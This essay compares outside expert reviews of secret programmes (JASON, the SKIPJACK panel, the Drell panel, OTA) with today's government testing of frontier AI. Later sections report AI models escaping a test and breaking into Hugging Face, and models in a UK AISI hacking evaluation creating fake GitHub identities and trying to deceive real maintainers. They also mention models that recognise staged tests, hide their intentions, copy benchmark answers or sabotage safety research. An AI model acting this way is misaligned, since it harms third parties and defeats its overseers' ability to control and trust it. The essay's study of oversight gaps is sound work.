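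JASON concluded that the plutonium in most types of primary would last more than 100 years, and that there were clear remedies for the other types. It also said that the laboratories had measured the strength of old plutonium mostly under slow, gentle conditions, and that it was unclear how much this showed about a pit during an implosion. JASON's most urgent request was for more peer review of the estimates for several weapons, and the laboratories had largely done this by the time the public version appeared.

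The finding eased the pressure to resume large-scale pit production for some time, according to Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal*. The American Physical Society noted in 2007 that the finding also called into question the need for a new warhead that NNSA was proposing. The Federation of American Scientists thought the warhead programme's real purpose was to keep the weapons factories running, so it predicted that the finding would probably not change policy much. That prediction looks at least partly right in the longer run, because NNSA adopted a plan in 2018 to make 80 pits a year.

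### The 2019 letter

In its report on the 2019 budget, a Senate committee directed NNSA to have JASON examine the plutonium again. The request was too broad for one summer, so NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff agreed that JASON would write a short letter first and do a full study later if needed. NNSA sent the letter to Congress with its own reply (NNSA, 2020).

In its letter, JASON reported no sign of an impending problem but said that the laboratories had not given research on ageing enough priority. It worried that they might be using their computer codes on pits too old for the codes to handle reliably. It urged the government to re-establish pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible", because new factories would take so long to build that some pits in the stockpile would reach eighty years old even if everything went well. The recommendation was a reasonable precaution, but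 JASON had not found that the old pits were failing.

NNSA had already decided to make pits when it sought this advice. It asked what precautions against ageing might be sensible "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability". JASON could have declined to comment on the decision to make pits but endorsed it, even though it had too little information that summer to assess the laboratories' research plan in detail.

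JASON's letter served as part of the justification for NNSA's current pit production plans, according to Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, although the plan to make 80 pits a year was older than the letter. JASON's complaint about neglected research also led Congress to require a ten-year research programme, which began in fiscal year 2021 and should cost about $1 billion, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2025).

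JASON finished a full study in March 2026. NNSA at first redacted the entire unclassified summary when it was requested, as described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). NNSA released the summary on 7 August but has withheld the full report.

| Study | Time available | Finding on ageing | Advice on new pits |
|---|---|---|---|
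| 2006 | Nearly two years of briefings and meetings | Most primaries should last over 100 years | Outside the six questions |
| 2019 | One summer | No impending problem, but too little research | Resume production as soon as possible |
| 2026 | A full study | Slow ageing, with some effects seen since 2010, and no doubt about present performance | Establish capabilities that "may be needed" |

Both sides in the argument over pits can quote these studies. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports changes that nobody had seen in 2006, and its assurance covers only how the weapons perform now. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that little if anything has changed since 2006. But the summary does not support much urgency, although NNSA had claimed that many ageing pits would need replacing in the coming years. A legislator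 who read only the 2019 letter would have got a rather different impression from one who read all three.

### What JASON said about AI in 2017

In January 2017 JASON gave the Defense Department a report called *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*. It studied a research field, a much broader subject than whether a particular system was safe. *Pit Lifetime* lists 13 authors, so a reader can look up whether they know about metals or explosions. FAS's account of the AI report names no authors, and Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* attributes it only to JASON scientists, so a reader cannot tell how many of them had ever trained a neural network.

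The report is strongest on engineering. JASON recognised that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had produced broad successes that nobody had foreseen. But it called these networks "almost unknowably intricate" and warned that people had very little intuition for how they fail. Researchers had not systematically studied whether such systems were reliable, easy to debug or open to attack, and it was unclear whether the usual methods for verifying software would work on them. JASON thought this might keep the military from using AI in weapons.

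This would still be a fair description almost ten years later. An official who took the 2017 warning seriously would have known what to ask a contractor about.

JASON did worse on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It saw a revolution in AI but "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", and thought AGI was getting more attention than its progress deserved, according to ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. It said existing weapons with some autonomy were not even a small step towards machines that set their own goals. It also expected deep learning to become one component of more complicated hybrid systems. That was partly right, since today's models rely on search tools and other software, but the trained network contributes far more to their abilities than this prediction suggests.

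In JASON's defence, it was describing what was visible in January 2017, five months before researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Few specialists predicted what would follow. But JASON also dismissed fears that AI threatened humanity's existence as at best "uninformed". Those fears were mostly about future systems, and the lack of progress towards AGI in 2017 was weak evidence about what researchers might build by 2027. It would also be hard to call Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the pioneers of deep learning, uninformed. In 2023 they signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though plenty of experts still disagree with them.

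The Defense Department might have relied on the forecast most in planning for the next decade, and that is where it went out of date soonest. By 2026 a single model could write software, work through unfamiliar games and help with research. The OpenAI models that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face also looked much more purposeful than the systems JASON had in mind.

### Attempts to shut it down

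In March 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, ended its 42-year-old contract with JASON after the group refused to accept members DARPA had picked. Some weeks later JASON found a new sponsor, the Pentagon office that supervises DARPA.

The next attempt came on 28 March 2019, when the Pentagon cancelled the competition for a new contract days before the existing one ran out. According to the letter quoted in *Pentagon Cans JASON Even as Group Works Three Studies for NNSA* (Leone, 2019), the Pentagon's research office needed only one more study, so a general contract did "not make economic sense". That may have been true for the research office, but the contract served the whole government, and NNSA alone was planning three studies, including the one on plutonium. Officials in the research office would not discuss the matter.

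Representative Jim Cooper revealed the cancellation at a hearing in April. NNSA then announced that it would fund JASON until at least January 2020, according to Lobner (2019). On 3 May, members of Congress from both parties and both chambers protested that the Pentagon was depriving other agencies of "sober and sound advice", as Aftergood (2019) reports in *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*. Congress then ordered the Pentagon to reach a new arrangement with the group (FAS, 2019). When the Pentagon still requested no money for JASON, the House added $3 million to cover the group's overheads. MITRE, the only bidder, won the new contract in February 2021.

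Because JASON picks its own members, an administration can't fill it with political allies or unqualified people. FAS contrasts this with the Defense Business Board, another Pentagon advisory panel, where the Trump administration had recently done so. But if physicists choose JASON's members, they may be slow to notice that the group needs more people from another field, and a sponsor can do little except ask. DARPA's demand would have threatened JASON's independence even if DARPA had been right about which skills were missing.

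Having several customers protected JASON's funding in a way that choosing its own members did not. When one office tried to close JASON down, NNSA had work under way that it wanted finished, and members of Congress who had used the studies were willing to defend the group. A panel on frontier AI that depended on a single agency would probably be easier to shut down, especially if nobody outside that agency could read its reports.

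JASON's contract was due to expire again on 27 August 2026. In May the Pentagon asked university-affiliated and federally funded research centres whether they wanted to manage the group. It is unclear who won, but HigherGov (2026) lists a separate management order, worth up to $7.0 million, that runs until the end of February 2027. The 2021 contract's description gives examples of study topics, including cyber security, space systems, sensors and plutonium, but not AI. JASON may still have studied AI in 2025 or 2026, since the list is incomplete and many of the group's reports are secret.

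### Does it answer only what its sponsors ask?

An agency can ask JASON a narrow question and avoid a more awkward one. In the plutonium studies, NNSA asked how long the pits would last but did not ask whether the country needed so many. The 2019 question shows how easily a sponsor can write its own policy into the wording.

JASON members have sometimes also worked on their own ideas. In 1967, according to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, some became alarmed by talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, including a senior officer's remark that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time". Without waiting for the Pentagon to raise the question, they wrote a study of what would happen, which argued against using the weapons. Critics later condemned the study on ethical grounds, and some of the members who wrote it came to agree.

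Congress can also choose the question JASON studies, as it did for all three plutonium studies. This works reasonably well when legislators know a secret exists. Nuclear Watch New Mexico knew about the ageing experiments and could ask Senator Bingaman for a review. If a developer were secretly testing whether its models resist being shut down, legislators might not know there was anything to review. JASON's members would also have to hear about the tests, and clearances alone would not ensure that.

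### Would the method work on a frontier model?

The 2006 study had advantages that a study of a frontier model would lack. Plutonium behaves the same way from one year to the next, and if JASON had made a mistake, it would have had years to correct it before any pit reached the age in question. A developer may replace a model within months, so a group that meets in summer and reports in autumn could end up assessing a model that is no longer in use. A study of testing methods would stay useful for longer. JASON could examine, for example, how to estimate time horizons or how many training samples an auditor should read.

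Physicists also had theories that let them predict things they hadn't seen. They knew the half-lives of the radioactive atoms in a pit very accurately, and could calculate that swelling was unlikely. AI researchers can often predict how much a larger model's average performance will improve, but they have no comparable theory for predicting whether it will hide its intentions. The nuclear laboratories could check their simulations against real explosions. Nobody can safely run an equivalent test on an AI model that might cause a catastrophe, so testers have to rely on staged situations that the model may recognise as staged.

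NNSA paid for the plutonium study and oversaw the laboratories that had the evidence, so it could have their scientists brief JASON. An agency that commissioned a similar study of a private company's model would need the company to cooperate. If the government ran the project, or controlled it closely enough, it could order the project's staff to hand over training records and test results. Secrecy might then make JASON's work easier, although the agency that commissioned the study would also decide what JASON saw and who read its findings.

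Members would also need time, since their two years with the laboratories produced a much better-supported judgement than their work in the summer of 2019 did. But a developer's staff might prefer a quick review, and an agency in a hurry to use a model might want only a letter.

JASON would be most useful where the problem resembles one that its members already know. In *Plutonium Aging*, JASON warns that statistical analysis is difficult and risky when it relies on historical data collected for other purposes, and recommends full documentation and rigorous outside review. OpenAI faced much the same problem when it used records from past training to judge whether accidentally grading models' reasoning had done any harm. A physicist who had never trained a language model could raise that objection, but would need help from someone with that experience to estimate how large the undetected effect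 might be.

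## What happened when outside experts were cleared to review one secret system?

JASON studies whatever its sponsors bring it. An overseer of a frontier model would have the narrower task of judging one system whose owner vouches for it. Between 1985 and 1993, outside experts attempted similar reviews of a cipher, nuclear weapons and a planned missile defence. The cipher is the best test of such reviews because the government later published it, so other specialists could check the reviewers' verdict.

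### Five cryptographers and the NSA's cipher

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but let police decrypt them with a court order. At the start of each call, the chip sent a short block of data called the law enforcement access field. Police who intercepted it could recover the call's key if two separate agents each handed over their part of the chip's own key.

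The encryption itself came from SKIPJACK, a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Many cryptographers saw no reason to trust a cipher they could not read, especially one from an agency that eavesdrops. So President Clinton offered outside experts access to it and asked them to publish their findings. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the government, invited eleven people. They would need clearances and have to keep the cipher's workings secret, and six of them declined.

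The other five were Ernest Brickell, Dorothy Denning, Stephen Kent, David Maher and Walter Tuchman. Some of them were only partly outsiders. Brickell worked at Sandia, a government nuclear weapons laboratory. Denning was one of the few academic cryptographers who publicly defended the Clipper chip. Maher worked at AT&T, which was putting the chip into a phone encryption device, and he kept working on the device during the review. According to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the government had agreed to buy a significant number of these devices.

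An anonymous critic in a 1993 mailing-list thread, *technical review of the Slipjack algorithm*, raised a different objection, complaining that the panel's members were at best cryptographers and asking whether any were cryptanalysts, who specialise in breaking ciphers. This was unfair to Brickell, who had broken a well-known encryption scheme in the 1980s, but the question is a good one to ask about any panel. Someone who builds AI models may likewise have little practice in making one misbehave.

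The panel met for three days in June and three in July, and dated its report 28 July, just over five weeks after it began. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes how the cipher's designer explained every feature to the panel, and how the head of the NSA's evaluation team told them how the agency had tried to break it. Between the meetings, Denning ran tests on a supercomputer at the NSA, which the agency's staff helped to program. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford who was not on the panel, suggested some of the tests. Kent compared SKIPJACK with other secret NSA ciphers he already knew.

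The panel openly acknowledged that its review was limited. Dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break SKIPJACK, many of them for at least a year. Matching that effort would have taken many person-years, so the panel mostly examined how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, and added some tests of its own.

### What the panel concluded

The panel judged that there was no significant risk that anyone would break SKIPJACK in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every possible key. SKIPJACK's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 bits for DES, the standard public cipher of the time. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so trying them all would take 2²⁴ times as much work as it would for DES. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, SKIPJACK would cost as much to break after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years, in 2029, as DES did in 1993.

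Anyone could have done this calculation without a clearance, because the key lengths were public. It is less reassuring than it looks, because it leaves out what breaking DES cost in 1993. The panel noted that nobody had demonstrated the ability to break DES. That same summer, the cryptographer Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in a few hours. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a working machine in 1998 for less than $250,000. At the rate of progress the panel assumed, a government willing to spend a thousand times as much as other attackers could break SKIPJACK about fifteen years before the others could.

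The clearance mattered for the second conclusion, that there was no significant risk of a shortcut that would avoid trying every key. Denning tested SKIPJACK and found that its output looked random and did not correlate with the key or the original message. The panel checked for certain symmetries that make an attack easier and found none. It also concluded that differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and studies how the results differ, would be no faster than trying every key.

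Tests like these can expose a bad cipher, but a weak one can pass most of them, so the panel's confidence depended heavily on the NSA's account of its own work. Relying on that account was reasonable for five people with five weeks, but it meant the panel was partly vouching for the agency it was supposed to check.

The panel's third conclusion was that SKIPJACK would remain strong even if an attacker knew exactly how it worked. The panel still thought the cipher should stay secret, because someone who knew it could build a device that worked with real Clipper chips but gave the police no way to decrypt its messages.

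### The flaw next to the cipher

Clinton had asked the experts to assess the algorithm. The panel also looked into the access field, the storage of keys and the chip's resistance to tampering, but some of these parts were still being designed, so it left them for a final report, which apparently never appeared.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested one of the postponed parts the following year. He did not know how SKIPJACK worked, and most details of the access field were also secret. But the NSA had invited him to its headquarters, given him sample encryption cards and agreed that he could publish what he found. He experimented with a card and discovered that its check for a valid access field was too weak, so a user could use the strong encryption while leaving the police unable to read the messages. The New York Times put the story on its front page.

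NIST's June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the flaw did not expose users' messages to anyone. It added that the method was too slow to be much use for phone calls, and that government researchers had known and accepted that a determined user could defeat the police access feature.

NIST was right that Blaze had not contradicted the panel's verdict on the cipher. But he had undermined one of the panel's main reasons for keeping it secret by showing that he could make a rogue device without knowing how SKIPJACK worked. Government researchers may already have known this was possible, but nothing in the panel's report indicates that anyone told its members. The members wrote that the staff gave them all the information they requested, but they may not have thought to ask about this.

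Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway. It required special hardware just when software encryption was becoming practically free, and its database of keys would have been a very attractive target for spies. By the end of the 1990s, the government had given up on the idea.

A panel reviewing a frontier model could end up in a similar position. If asked to assess the model, it might do that well and leave the monitoring software, or the model's permissions inside the company, for a later report. A narrow remit lets a small panel finish, so I don't think widening it is always the solution. But whoever receives the report needs to know which parts of the system nobody has looked at.

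### Other cryptographers get to look

The government declassified SKIPJACK on 24 June 1998. *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) reports that a group in Israel posted its first observations the next day, after several hours of analysis. Another group was working on SKIPJACK at the same time, and the two exchanged ideas.

SKIPJACK scrambles a message in 32 rounds, and cryptographers often test such a cipher by seeing how many rounds they can break. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) broke 31 in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, with a new form of differential cryptanalysis that uses differences that can never occur. If two messages differ in a particular way before a certain stretch of 24 rounds, there is another particular difference they cannot have after it, whatever the key. Any trial key that would produce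 that impossible difference must be wrong.

With enough pairs of messages, this eliminates about seven-eighths of the keys, and the attacker tries the rest. The whole attack takes about 2⁷⁸ encryptions, which is four times faster than trying all 2⁸⁰ keys but still far too slow to be practical. Biham and colleagues found that against all 32 rounds, each pair eliminated too few keys for the work it required, making the attack slower than trying every key.

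The panel's main verdict therefore held, but only narrowly. SKIPJACK contains 320 operations called XORs, a simple way of combining bits. Removing just three of them would have let an ordinary computer of the late 1990s break the full 32 rounds in a few seconds. The NSA may have worked out precisely how much protection the cipher needed, or it may have been lucky. It would be unfair to blame the panel for missing a method that nobody had published in 1993. Still, a legislator could not have told from the phrase "no significant risk" whether the cipher had a large safety margin or almost none.

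The open reviewers also made mistakes. The other group claimed attacks on versions with 24, 25 and 28 rounds, and in 2001 the cryptographer Louis Granboulan found a problem in those attacks. Only the NSA and the panel itself could have caught a similar mistake in 1993.

SKIPJACK was a good cipher, so a panel that simply believed the NSA would also have got the right answer. We therefore can't tell from this case whether this panel of five would have caught a bad cipher in five weeks. A cipher is also much easier to review than a frontier model. The NSA deliberately designed SKIPJACK so that people could evaluate it, and it is short enough for one person to understand completely.

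### Three physicists and the nuclear stockpile

In December 1990 a panel of three physicists reported to the House Armed Services Committee on the safety of American nuclear weapons. Sidney Drell of Stanford, a member of JASON, chaired the panel. The other members were John Foster, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. They knew the subject far better than most of the officials who had to act on their advice.

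The panel's published report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), covers two kinds of accident. A weapon could explode with a nuclear yield, or its conventional explosive could go off and scatter plutonium. The second kind might contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one square kilometre for a fire that did not set off the explosive.

Since 1968 the government's standard had been that a warhead in an accident should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of detonating. To meet it, engineers at Sandia had developed a system with two switches, each of which blocks electrical power until it receives the right signal. One signal comes from the operator and the other from the weapon's motion in flight. Tests suggested that an accident would get past one switch less than once in a thousand times. If the switches fail independently, an accident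 would get past both less than once in a million. Another part is meant to break in a fire and disable the weapon before the heat can defeat the switches. Sandia had this system in 1972, but by the time of the report only about 52% of the stockpile had it.

The panel was most worried about these weapons:

- The SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while standing ready for take-off. Its warhead lacked the modern switches. Since 1974, people had repeatedly warned that a fire or a collision on the runway could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion.
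- The Trident II, a new submarine missile. Its W88 warheads used conventional high explosive and sat around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. If a crew dropped a missile while loading it, the motor might set off the warheads.
- Some nuclear artillery shells, which had a serious safety problem that the government had quickly begun to fix.

Officials had considered the Trident II's risks in 1983. A less sensitive explosive existed, but it held only about two-thirds as much energy per pound. Using it would have meant a modest cut in each warhead's power, a range perhaps 10% shorter, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. The officials judged the safety benefit insignificant because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places.

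The panel was not convinced, because there was too little data to say how likely a loading accident was to detonate the motor, or how likely that explosion was to detonate the warheads. Changing the motor's fuel would reduce the missile's range by less than 4%. The panel wanted a national review of whether to continue with the weapon as it was, but did not demand a redesign.

It also disagreed with official estimates of the risk of a nuclear explosion. Older computer models had treated an accident in two dimensions. In the previous three years, faster computers had made three-dimensional calculations possible, and these showed that the older models were inadequate and sometimes misleading. For some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than anyone had believed. A lay reviewer could have read every safety certificate without discovering this, because the certificates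 relied on the older models.

The panel commended the responsible departments for their safety record, because no accident had ever produced a nuclear explosion and none had scattered plutonium since 1968. But it would not accept a good record as proof of safety. It wrote that in any dispute, the burden should be on showing that a weapon was safe, and a lack of evidence that it was unsafe should not be enough. It also admitted that nobody could confirm a one-in-a-million risk for every possible accident.

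Some of the panel's sharpest criticism was about expertise. The government had recently created a committee of senior officials to oversee weapon safety. The panel observed that the committee's members were usually not nuclear weapons experts and had many other duties. It recommended "red teams" of specialists who had not worked on a weapon to look for faults in it. If a team could not settle a disagreement with the designers, it would be able to take the matter to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. The panel also recommended a training course of about a month for new officials.

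### What changed, and who deserves credit

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had taken the SRAM-A off alert in June 1990, six months before the panel reported. He acted after the danger became public, although officials had heard about it for sixteen years. The panel thought taking the missiles off alert was not enough, because they were still in reserve and crews might load them again in a crisis, when accidents would be more likely.

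*Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the campaigners at the Los Alamos Study Group, says the panel's concerns were mostly resolved by 1995, partly because the government had retired older weapons. Many of those weapons would have been retired anyway after the Cold War ended, so it is hard to say how much the panel contributed. The Navy kept the conventional explosive in the W88.

Two earlier panels, in 1985 and 1988, had raised many of the same concerns. One found it distressing that engineers had identified ways in 1973 to make the stockpile safer, but the government did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. The Drell panel contributed partly by repeating these warnings to Congress in public, and the weapons laboratories could not easily dismiss its members.

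Publication also helped other experts contribute. A scientific journal printed part of the report as *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), along with a preliminary assessment by Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore. Legislators who wanted to ban nuclear tests had asked Kidder how the safety problems affected the need for testing. He later estimated that putting modern safety features into the warheads of three missiles would take 10 to 20 test explosions. Senators then asked him to reconsider the figure. Congress had a second specialist to question, which is rare in the secret programmes described earlier.

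### The Office of Technology Assessment on missile defence

The Office of Technology Assessment was a permanent part of Congress, created in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. Its staff wrote long studies of technical questions with the help of outside advisers, and some of them held clearances.

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles, partly from space. The next year Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, used classified information to write a paper on the subject for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. He concluded that the prospect of a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too remote to serve as a basis for policy. Pentagon officials wanted the office to withdraw the paper. The office had other experts review it and refused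 to withdraw it.

A fuller study in 1985 concluded that the United States could not assure its population's survival if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. Congress then ordered a classified study, with a public version, of whether the defences were feasible, whether they could survive being attacked, and whether anyone could write the software to run them.

The office gave Congress the classified study in 1987. The public version came out in 1988 after a long Pentagon security review, without much of the material on how the Soviet Union might evade or destroy the defences. It still included the conclusion that the software had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time the system had to work in a real war. Nobody could test the system beforehand against a real nuclear attack.

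Software engineers outside government could debate that conclusion, since it relied mostly on experience with other large programs, but they could not debate the missing material. There may have been good reasons to keep that material from the Soviet Union, but the Pentagon was also promoting the system that the material put in doubt. Members of Congress with clearances could read the full study but couldn't use the secret part to answer a colleague who cited the public part.

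### How the reviews compare

| | SKIPJACK panel | Drell panel | Office of Technology Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Just over five weeks | Part of 1990 | More than a year for the classified study |
| Remit | The cipher, with the rest of the system put off | The weapons, the safety standards and the process for enforcing them | Feasibility, survival under attack and software |
| Independent tests | A few, on NSA computers and with NSA help | None reported | None of the hardware; mainly analysis |
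| Who received the result | The public, without the cipher's details | Congress, with a public report and a classified section | Congress, with a public version that left out secret material |

None of the reviewers could run a full set of tests without help from the people they were reviewing. The Drell panel still managed well because its members understood the laboratories' calculations and could see where data was missing. It also had sixteen years of warnings to draw on. A new AI project might have no comparable record of warnings, or the warnings might be in messages between researchers that nobody thinks to show a panel.

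Who invites the reviewers may also matter. The administration that was promoting Clipper chose the SKIPJACK reviewers, and their verdict was favourable. Congress commissioned the other two reviews, which were much more critical. Three cases can't establish a pattern, especially since SKIPJACK was in fact sound and the SRAM-A was dangerous. Still, a legislator has more reason to believe a favourable verdict from a panel that neither the developer nor its government sponsor picked.

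### What Congress lost in 1995

The Republicans who won Congress in the 1994 elections closed the Office of Technology Assessment in September 1995 as part of a plan to cut Congress's own spending. The office cost a little over $20 million a year. Critics said Congress could get the same advice elsewhere. They also said the office was slow, and its studies did often take more than a year.

But Congress lost people who could read a classified technical argument and who answered to legislators of both parties. They could explain their findings to members afterwards and return to a subject as it changed, as they did with missile defence. Congress could still appoint a panel like Drell's for a particular question, but such a panel has no permanent staff to finish what it leaves undone. When the SKIPJACK reviewers postponed their work on the rest of the Clipper system, nobody in Congress was responsible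 for making sure they completed it.

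## Who in government can assess a frontier model now?

Most of the US government's ability to test frontier models is in the executive branch, at a small testing centre in the Commerce Department and at the NSA. In 2026 the White House gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models need government scrutiny, and it took closer control of the Commerce centre. Congress still gets much of its information about the models from their developers.

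### A small centre with a good reputation

The Biden administration created the Commerce centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The centre is part of NIST, the standards institute that recruited the SKIPJACK reviewers.

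*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which matters because testers learn little about how well a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to help with one. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed such agreements in 2024, and renegotiated versions of both were in force when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

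The number of evaluations does not show how thorough they were. One published evaluation compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other models on nine widely used public benchmarks. That helps a company choose a model, but it is much shallower than the work METR and Redwood Research did during three weeks inside OpenAI. CAISI's agreements also focus on abilities that matter for national security, such as hacking. They seem to deal less with how a developer trained its model or whether its safety case is sound.

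CAISI's staff may well be able to judge those things too. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes them as widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment, which aims to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. But nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to them.

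The centre also has very little money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, which is close to what agencies have been paying for JASON's part-time members. A $10 million loan from a government fund for modernising technology, spread over two years, brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. Reports put the centre's budget at either $10 million or about $15 million, depending on whether they count the loan.

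A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's annual funding to $20 million and write its duties into law, which would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre. Some members wanted much more, and a draft of another bill would have authorised $100 million, but a House rule limited them to $20 million.

### Two directors in one year

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He held the job for four days, according to Transformer. The White House abruptly asked him to resign, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions.

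*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder version, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. The accounts differ on who made the decision and whether he had started the job. Either way, CAISI lost a director who had worked on frontier models himself.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. That experience is relevant to running a scientific organisation, and a director does not have to run the tests personally. But Fall resigned after about three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman took over as acting head while remaining director of NIST.

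The centre still had no permanent director on 8 November, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). Neither of the directors chosen in 2026 stayed long enough to learn much on the job.

### The reports stop

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In early June, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told it to stop publishing while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, but it continued testing models internally. The White House had already made CAISI take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

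Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected within weeks. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" and pointed to its reports on security weaknesses in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). By August others in Congress were asking about it too, but the centre still wasn't publishing in November.

Officials had some good reasons to hold back the details. A report on exactly how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, and a developer that has seen the test questions can train its model to answer them. The second danger is real, since models copied published solutions to SWE-bench Pro. But outside engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro only because they could read it. CAISI could have kept its test questions secret and still published scores, methods and error rates, which would have preserved most of the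 benefit of both secrecy and openness.

When CAISI doesn't publish a report, Congress loses more than it may seem to, because any legislator's aide could read a public report and call a professor about it. Someone with a clearance may still be able to see an unpublished report, but can show it to very few people.

### Britain's larger institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work to CAISI's with much more money and more than three times as many staff. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and ABC News at about eight times. They are presumably using different totals for CAISI, $15 million and $10 million respectively, so UK AISI probably has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

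UK AISI's results are easier to see than CAISI's. The documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may understate what CAISI achieved, since a developer could fix a problem without crediting whoever found it, and some of CAISI's tests may have been classified. But with no reports to read, outsiders can only go by what the companies mention.

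UK AISI is also closer to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK counterpart of the NSA. UK AISI has no power to regulate developers either, but Transformer finds that it has more influence across the British government than CAISI has in Washington.

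Even a well-funded institute can lose control of a test. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access for a hacking evaluation and turned off some of their safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). These included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and trying to trick people who maintain real software.

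Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19. UK AISI's researchers did not fully understand why the models had switched from the test targets to real ones, and the institute began building stricter controls. The failure was embarrassing, but the institute made it public, and other testers could learn from the account.

### The NSA's secret benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models reach that level, but must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

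NIST has a smaller role. Officials must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when designing the process, but the order does not name NIST among those the NSA's director must consult about a particular model. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some administration officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

Developers take part voluntarily. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out any compulsory licence. In early August the White House briefed a handful of companies on the details. Reports cited by Nolan suggest that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national-security risk". A person familiar with the briefing told her that nobody had clearly defined either term.

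The companies were also told to send models that were nearly ready for launch, not early versions. A model that its developer does not plan to release might therefore never be reviewed, even if staff use it every day. Several officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review, so it is unclear who would be responsible for a technical mistake.

The benchmark measures hacking, the area the NSA knows best. An overseer could not learn from it whether a model hides its intentions or whether the developer's graders had seen its chain of thought. A model could fall below the hacking threshold and still be good at sabotaging safety research.

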